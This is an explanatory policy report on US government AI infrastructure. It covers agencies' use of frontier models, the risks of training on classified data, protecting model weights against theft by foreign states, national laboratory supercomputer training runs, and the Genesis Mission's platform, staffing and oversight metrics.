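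In July, the House committee approved a fiscal 2027 bill that would go further. ExecutiveGov reports that the bill would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations. It would also create a chief AI officer for all 18 agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The Senate committee reported its own bill in August, with a classified annex. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

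No public source shows how many GPUs are on the agencies' networks, how much power those GPUs use, or how the $9 billion that the White House approved for AI is divided. Public sources also don't show whether any agency has trained its own large language model.

The NSA's Bluffdale data center was designed for 65 megawatts, which could supply about 30,000 B200s if the agency replaced everything inside. That is less than a third of the number in the worked example. The agencies may have newer sites, but a gigawatt site would be hard to keep secret.

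The limited evidence suggests that the agencies mainly want access to companies' models. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, which was not yet public, even while the administration was trying to remove Anthropic from government work.

### Training on classified data

AI models on classified networks have mostly processed secret documents without being trained on them. An analyst enters a question and the relevant files, and the model's weights stay the same. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarizes the proposal. Training would take place in an accredited data center, on a copy of the company's model. The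 department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon would first test the approach on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

Agencies want this because looking up documents helps a model with facts more than with skills. In retrieval-augmented generation, the usual method today, software searches the files a user is allowed to see and passes the best matches to the model. This works well for finding a report about a particular ship, but much less well for recognizing a new type of radar in thousands of images or following an unusual dialect. A model learns those skills better from many examples.

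But a trained model can repeat what it learned. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and contact details. Later work found that larger models memorize more and that they memorize repeated passages most. A military model might therefore reveal an informant's name to a user who has a clearance but no right to know that name. Training a model to refuse such questions reduces the risk but doesn't remove the information from the weights.

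Retrieval avoids most of this problem because the software can check each user's permissions before it fetches a file. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* quotes Brian Raymond, chief executive of the data company Unstructured, making this argument. A model's weights have no such permissions, so the safest rule is to let people use a model only if they may see everything it trained on. If a model trains on data from five compartments and each admits a random 40% of analysts, only about 1% could use it. Real compartments overlap more than that, so the true share would be higher, but still far smaller than the agency hoped.

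An agency can instead fine-tune a separate version for each compartment. Fine-tuning takes little computing. In less than three weeks, 1,000 B200s could train twenty versions of a trillion-weight model on 10 billion tokens each. Testing and updating the twenty models would take much more work. The agency also can't reliably delete one document from a trained model, so if a secret gets into the wrong training set, the agency may have to go back to an earlier copy and train again.

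A sensible compromise is to train the model on skills that all its intended users are allowed to learn, and supply names, places and sources through retrieval. The contract also has to specify who owns the new weights, because government ownership of the data doesn't determine that. A company that took the weights back to its own laboratory would take some of the secrets with them.

### Protecting model weights against states

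The weights of a leading model are worth stealing even if they contain no secrets, because a thief gets the result of the training without paying for it. They are also easy to carry, since a model like Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would fit on one ordinary drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

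| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading state spy agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND recommends keeping few copies of the weights, limiting who can access them, monitoring those people, and narrowing the paths by which data can leave. The last measure is especially effective because the weights are far larger than the model's answers. A thief could copy out Kimi K3's weights in 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Capping the site's outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second would lengthen the theft to two weeks, giving guards time to notice, while still allowing about 300,000 tokens of text per second.

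The July 2025 AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers that could resist attacks by the most capable states. It assigned this work to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the government's standards institute, NIST. More than sixteen months later, no such standard appears to be public, though a classified one may exist.

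Congress has started on related measures. Section 6601 of U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) directs the NSA to issue guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the summary in Carahsoft's *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*. Section 1513 of the same defense law requires a security framework for companies that supply AI to the Pentagon. The House intelligence bill would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law and expand its role, CyberScoop reports. Guidance is voluntary unless a contract makes it binding, so an agency that signs a lease or cloud contract now should write its own security requirement into the agreement, such as RAND's fourth level with yearly tests by outside attackers the agency chooses.

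### Whether a government site would guard weights better

Supporters of government facilities argue that companies can't defend themselves against states. The Institute for Progress attributes this partly to a lack of expertise and partly to competition, since a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind one that doesn't. Even after tightening its security in May 2025, Anthropic did not expect to stop state programs that specifically target the company. A government site would have guards, cleared staff, an isolated network and help from counterintelligence officers from the start.

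The government has a mixed record of protecting its classified networks, especially from insiders. In 2013 Edward Snowden took files from the NSA. In 2016 a CIA programmer copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools from a classified network, and the agency learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks published some of the material a year later. The CIA's investigators could not tell whether the programmer had taken 180 gigabytes or 34 terabytes, because the agency had not properly monitored the network's users. About 20 copies of Kimi K3 would fit in 34 terabytes. Isolating a network protects well against remote attackers, but it doesn't keep out employees who have legitimate access.

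The location of the other copies of the weights matters even more. If the Pentagon runs a commercial model in a SCIF, the developer still has the same weights on its own clusters, and a thief will choose the easier target. The SCIF would then protect the government's questions and documents but do little to prevent theft of the weights. It would protect weights that exist nowhere else, such as those of a model trained on classified data. The need to protect such weights is the strongest reason for a government training site.

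For commercial models, the government would achieve more by helping developers secure their own sites. The Institute for Progress proposes making strong security a condition of federal help with land, power and permits. Trump dropped Biden's early version of that condition in July 2025, so a developer on federal land now has to meet a strong security standard only if the agency leasing the land puts one in the lease.

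## Running the facility: access, staff, software and the models trained

Argonne's Aurora has been fast enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 since it opened to researchers in January 2025. *AERIS* (2025), a paper about a weather model that runs on Aurora, lists a peak speed of 458 teraflops with 16-bit numbers for each of Aurora's GPUs. At 35% utilization, all 63,744 GPUs could perform 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about four times the compute used to train GPT-4. Nobody appears to have used Aurora this way. The largest language model training runs its users have described took about a thousandth of that.

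### The models trained so far

Argonne's main effort is AuroraGPT, a series of language models for science. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* described it as a trillion-parameter model whose training had just begun on 256 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes (servers with six GPUs each). Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* gives a lower target of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, and shows the training curve of a 7-billion-parameter model. A slide deck also titled *AuroraGPT* shows a newer 2-billion-parameter model, which trained stably through 7 trillion tokens.

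Intel's engineers trained another family of models there. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model called Mula, whose training used 2.4% of the machine. The engineers also built a 220-billion-parameter version but stopped training it after 100 billion tokens, because they only wanted to show that their software could handle a model of that size.

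The compute estimates for each run in the table use the formula from the sizing section. For the two Mula models, the estimates include only the parameters that each token uses.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT, 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| AuroraGPT, 2B | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| Mula, 7B | 6.9 billion (1.3 billion per token) | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
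| Mula, 220B | 220 billion (10 billion per token) | 0.1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | Not published | Not published | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, for comparison | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10^26 |

The largest model in the family took the least compute, so parameter count is a poor guide to how well a laboratory has trained a model. At 35% utilization, all of Aurora could complete either AuroraGPT run in under two and a half hours. Even a tenth of 10^26 FLOP, the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, is more than a hundred times the compute used in an AuroraGPT run.

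The smaller Mula model scored 47.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. A model of the same design from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, scored 50.5%. The two scores are close, which is good evidence that Intel's software works. But models at this level are years behind those of 2026, since GPT-4 already scored about 86% in 2023.

In 2023 Sajal Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge also ran a trillion-parameter model on Frontier at about 32% of peak speed. They were measuring speed and did not train the model to completion. The laboratories may have done larger runs without publishing them, especially on classified machines.

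Scientists often need a much smaller model. They can train a neural network on the results of a slow simulation to predict what the simulation would find. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told the POWER Podcast that such models of fusion plasmas run thousands to tens of thousands of times faster than the simulations. According to POWER's *The Genesis Mission*, Brookhaven National Laboratory is building one that could speed up calculations for the electricity grid a hundredfold. These models are reliable only for conditions similar to those in their training data, so engineers still need the full simulation to check an unusual design.

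### Data, software and people

A laboratory needs enough text to train a large model. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025), a talk about Argonne's project of that name, lists a general collection of 2 trillion tokens and about 100 million scientific papers. If a paper averages 10,000 tokens, the papers add up to 1 trillion tokens, a twentieth of what a dense trillion-parameter model needs by the usual rule of thumb. Many of the papers are PDF files, so software has to recover their formulas and tables. The same paper often appears in several collections, and the team has to remove the copies to limit memorization.

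Measurements are harder to use because a language model needs them as text. Argonne's researchers tried filling in simple templates from database records, but the results were so repetitive that they encouraged memorization. The researchers then had language models describe each record, with instructions to stay close to the facts.

Gil told FedScoop in November 2026 that the laboratories had brought hundreds of datasets up to standard, but that making the rest ready for AI would take "a huge amount of effort". The National Science Foundation is spending another $100 million on such datasets, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

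The software also has to suit the chips. Most training code is written for Nvidia's GPUs, so Argonne's programmers had to adapt their code to Intel's GPUs and change the sizes of some layers in Meta's Llama 3 to fit the hardware, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility reports. One round of fixes cut the time to prepare the data from about an hour to two minutes. Intel's engineers made their 220-billion-parameter model train 1.5 times as fast by rewriting parts of the code. An agency that picks an unusual chip because it is cheap should add the cost of this programming to the price.

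This work takes experienced people. Thakur's talk names 16 leaders for AuroraGPT, across groups for data, training, evaluation and other tasks. Argonne paid for the project from its internal research budget. Meta credited more than 500 people for Llama 3. The ten Office of Science laboratories employ 28,445 people, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026), but few of them can have run a large training job, because the laboratories have done hardly any. Reinforcement learning is a particular gap. Thakur describes fine-tuning the model on conversations and adjusting it to people's preferences after pretraining, but not the large-scale reinforcement learning on difficult tasks that led to much of the recent progress.

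### Pay and recruitment

Most civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year. National laboratories can pay more, and their advertised salaries for senior computing staff often reach about $250,000. Leading AI companies commonly advertise $300,000 or more for research engineers and add stock that can be worth more than the salary.

Paying market rates would still cost much less than the hardware. A training team of 150 people would cost $45 million a year at $300,000 each, including benefits, or $150 million at $1 million each. The 100,000-GPU machine in the example costs $1.2 billion a year. If the better-paid team reached 35% utilization and the other only 25%, it would get 40% more computing from the same machine, worth about $480 million a year. The extra $105 million in pay would be worthwhile if it produced that difference. But some engineers would earn far more than the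 director of their laboratory, which the Department of Energy and Congress may not accept.

Career incentives are an obstacle as well as pay. Lockwood points out that laboratory researchers advance by publishing papers and winning grants, while engineers at AI companies advance by building things that customers use. A long training run needs people who will spend months fixing faults, even though that work would not lead to a paper. A laboratory could make this work a separate career with its own promotions, or borrow engineers from its suppliers, as happened with Intel on Aurora. The Genesis Mission is also piloting a four-year doctoral fellowship that combines AI with a scientific field, but its first graduates will not be available before about 2030.

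### Keeping a long run going

Large laboratory machines typically limit each job to about a day so that other users get a turn. A job that needs months therefore has to save its state, stop and wait in the queue again each time it reaches the limit, unless the laboratory gives it a standing reservation. The job also has to recover from hardware failures, which happen perhaps every half hour on 100,000 GPUs.

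After a failure, the run goes back to its last saved state, called a checkpoint. Saving too rarely wastes work, and saving too often wastes time on the saving itself. A standard approximation gives the best interval:

time between checkpoints ≈ √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

If a save takes one minute and failures come every 30 minutes, the best interval between saves is about 8 minutes. The machine then loses about 13% of its time to saving and another 13% to repeating lost work, before counting the time to restart. If a save takes 10 seconds, the best interval falls to about 3 minutes and the total loss to about 11%. For a trillion-parameter model, whose full state takes 16 terabytes, a 10-second save needs storage that can write 1.6 terabytes per second. Fast storage can therefore add as much useful computing as thousands of extra GPUs.

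Software can reduce the losses further. Vooturi and colleagues kept two checkpoints, so that a crash during a save could not destroy the only good copy. They started each run with spare nodes, which the software swapped in automatically when others failed. Some faulty nodes kept running but produced invalid numbers, which can spread through the whole model, so the software checked every GPU for them. With these measures, the team scaled up to 1,024 nodes, or 9.6% of Aurora, at about 90% efficiency. In a test, the weather model's developers used 10,080 nodes, nearly all of Aurora, at about 37% of peak speed.

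### What the Genesis platform offers

The Genesis Mission is meant to spare each research team most of this work. Its central product is the American Science and Security Platform, which connects the 17 national laboratories' computers, data and experimental facilities with companies' clouds. The platform includes the American Science Cloud, a shared system for storing and distributing scientific data and AI models. Congress gave the department $150 million for this kind of work in the July 2025 reconciliation law, before the mission existed.

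The Department of Energy wants the platform to host frontier-scale models for scientists at all its laboratories and to run hundreds of AI agents on long tasks at once. An agent might read the literature, choose a simulation, run it at one laboratory and then plan an experiment at another. The platform is supposed to work on open, restricted and classified systems. The department plans a trillion-parameter science model but has not yet announced one or given a date for it.

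On June 24, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that it called the "first tangible demonstration" of the platform. The agency credited AI, high-performance computing and 3D printing together for the shorter schedule and lower cost, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed.

The department showed the platform on July 22, a month before the order's deadline for a first working version. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that, after several delays, the audience saw a recorded video, which disappointed some. The video showed the Model Access Gateway, where a user chooses an AI model and gets a key to use it without a separate purchase. Researchers can also use simulation agents and laboratory datasets, and add their own tools.

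Users log in through a single sign-on with accounts from their own institutions. The laboratories spent months on it because both the software and the administrative rules had to change. The rules were probably the harder part, since much of the software seems to have existed already. Lockwood estimated in 2024 that at least 75% of the software for a national research network was commercially available. In 2025, Argonne's own AI service already accepted logins from more than 1,100 institutions' systems, though it was open only to the laboratory and its computing facility's users.

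According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Gil told a supercomputing conference in November that the mission had received more than 5,000 proposals in its first year and started 297 projects across all 50 states. That is a success rate of about 6%. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists projects including a digital copy of a fusion device, chips for extreme environments and a system that runs particle accelerators. Gil also said that many scientific instruments still need upgrades. His published claims cover projects, partners and tools, but not a large model trained by the department.

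### Whose models the laboratories run

Laboratory scientists already rely mostly on models built elsewhere. In September 2025 Argonne's AI service offered about 30 models, and only four were versions of AuroraGPT. The rest included open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. Running the models on Argonne's own computers keeps researchers' questions and data inside the laboratory. By then the service had generated just over 10 billion tokens, which the platform would produce in about 0.6 seconds at the department's goal of at least a trillion tokens per minute.

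The laboratories use closed models too. In February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. A Brookhaven researcher used OpenAI's o3-mini-high to help derive an equation about interacting magnetic spins, although the model's answers contained quite a few errors. Los Alamos ran OpenAI's o3 on its own machine, an arrangement that still seems unusual because a company has to trust the laboratory with its model's weights.

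The mission's plans assume that this reliance will continue. A presentation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL, 2026) describes its modeling effort as combining industry's frontier models with the department's scientific expertise. This division of labor is reasonable because the department has data and simulations that companies lack, and companies have far better general models. But it leaves scientists dependent on the companies' terms.

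Donated access also runs out. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, and by November the total had reached $2.5 billion. If all of that were GPU time at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, it would pay for about 95,000 GPUs for a year. But much of it is access to models and expert help. Microsoft's share, for example, includes $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). At the same price, that would keep about 500 GPUs running for the three years.

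### How researchers get time

The Department of Energy gives out time on its largest open machines through competitions. About 60% goes through a program called INCITE, which is open to researchers anywhere and favors work that needs a very large computer. Another 20% goes to projects that serve the department's own priorities, and laboratory directors award the rest, often to newcomers and urgent work. Applicants to INCITE usually submit in June and start the following January, so an AI researcher's method may be out of date by the time the project starts.

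A typical large award is far too small to train a frontier model. An Argonne-led team that models the genomes of viruses and other organisms received 270,000 node-hours on Aurora, according to insideHPC's *Exascale* (2025). That is equivalent to using the whole machine for about 25 hours, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP at 35% utilization. This is about eleven times the compute used for either AuroraGPT run, but a fortieth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

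Lockwood wants AI experts from outside government to help review requests to train AI models, because scientific reviewers may fund ideas that AI researchers already know are flawed. He also wants faster decisions, even if more projects fail. Outside experts would probably improve the choices, but many work for companies that sell chips or models, so the department would need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

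Private partners get computing time by contract rather than through the public competitions. AMD's half of Lux is reserved this way, and investors in Argonne's proposed center would presumably want a similar arrangement. Universities can also apply to the National AI Research Resource, which had supported more than 400 research teams by September 2025. Its awards suit a group that needs a few dozen GPUs for several months, but they are far too small to pretrain a leading model.

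The pilot's first call for proposals, in early 2024, gave priority to research on safe and trustworthy AI. The Department of Energy does not appear to have reserved a share of Lux or any other machine for safety research, or for government tests of companies' models. Such a share could be small. One percent of a 100,000-GPU machine is 1,000 GPUs, enough to run between 15 and 125 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, depending on the setup. Testers need to start on short notice when a new model arrives, so a yearly competition for computing time would not work for them.

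### Dividing 100,000 GPUs among 297 projects

Gil wants to give scientists enough computing that "compute scarcity" no longer limits them. If the department had the 100,000-GPU example machine and divided it equally among the mission's 297 projects, each would get about 337 GPUs all year, or the whole machine for about 30 hours. At 35% utilization, the machine can do 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year.

| Use of the machine | FLOP | Comparison |
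|---|---|---|
| One project's equal share for a year | 8.4 × 10^24 | 40% of GPT-4's training |
| The same, if investors keep half the machine | 4.2 × 10^24 | 20% of GPT-4's training |
| Whole machine for 15 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 |
| Whole machine for 74 days | 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4's training |
| Whole machine for almost two years | 4.8 × 10^27 | Estimated largest run of late 2026 |

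With an equal share of the computing time, no project could repeat the training of GPT-4 from 2023, let alone train a frontier model of 2026. The share would still be large for a scientific project. By the usual rule of thumb, a team could use it to train a dense model with about 260 billion parameters, though a careful team would use much of it on experiments first.

The department could train one large shared model and still support individual projects. Reserving the whole machine for 74 days, a fifth of the year, would allow a training run as large as Grok 4's and leave each project with about 270 GPUs for the year on average. The department would have to set that time aside before the competitions, because 297 teams in 50 states will defend the shares they have already won. It would also need a team that could use the time well, and the experience with AuroraGPT suggests that finding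 one would be harder than reserving the time.

The machine in this example does not exist yet. Lux has 1.75 million node-hours a year for the Genesis Mission, an average of about 5,900 for each of the 297 projects. That is equivalent to running one eight-GPU server for about two-thirds of the year.

### Measures for an overseer

An overseer in Congress or the department can judge a facility from a few figures. The warning signs below are rules of thumb for a machine bought to train large models. A machine meant for inference or many small projects needs different warning signs.

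| Measure | What to request | Warning sign after the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in use | Share of all GPU-hours with a job running | Below 80% |
| Utilization | Share of peak speed in the largest training runs | Below 25% |
| Largest single job | Share of the machine used at once, and for how long | No training run above 20% of the machine for a week |
| Time lost to failures | Hours spent on saving, restarting and repeating work | More than 15% of a long run |
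| Waiting time | Time from application to first run, for the median and the slowest tenth | A median of more than three months |
| Results | Models and findings that outsiders use a year later | Only counts of partners, projects and papers |

Each figure can mislead on its own. Badly written jobs can keep a machine in use 100% of the time, so hours in use mean little without utilization. The department's largest computing centers already track how much time goes to jobs that occupy at least a fifth of a machine, but users can meet such a target by spreading a small job over more nodes than it needs. A laboratory can shorten the queue by turning more applicants away, so it should report the number of rejections alongside waiting time.

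Results are the hardest to measure. The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. The department does not appear to have published a starting value or a way to calculate productivity. Narrower targets would be easier to check. For the fusion project, for example, the department could record how many weeks engineers now need to test a design change and compare that with the figure for 2028.
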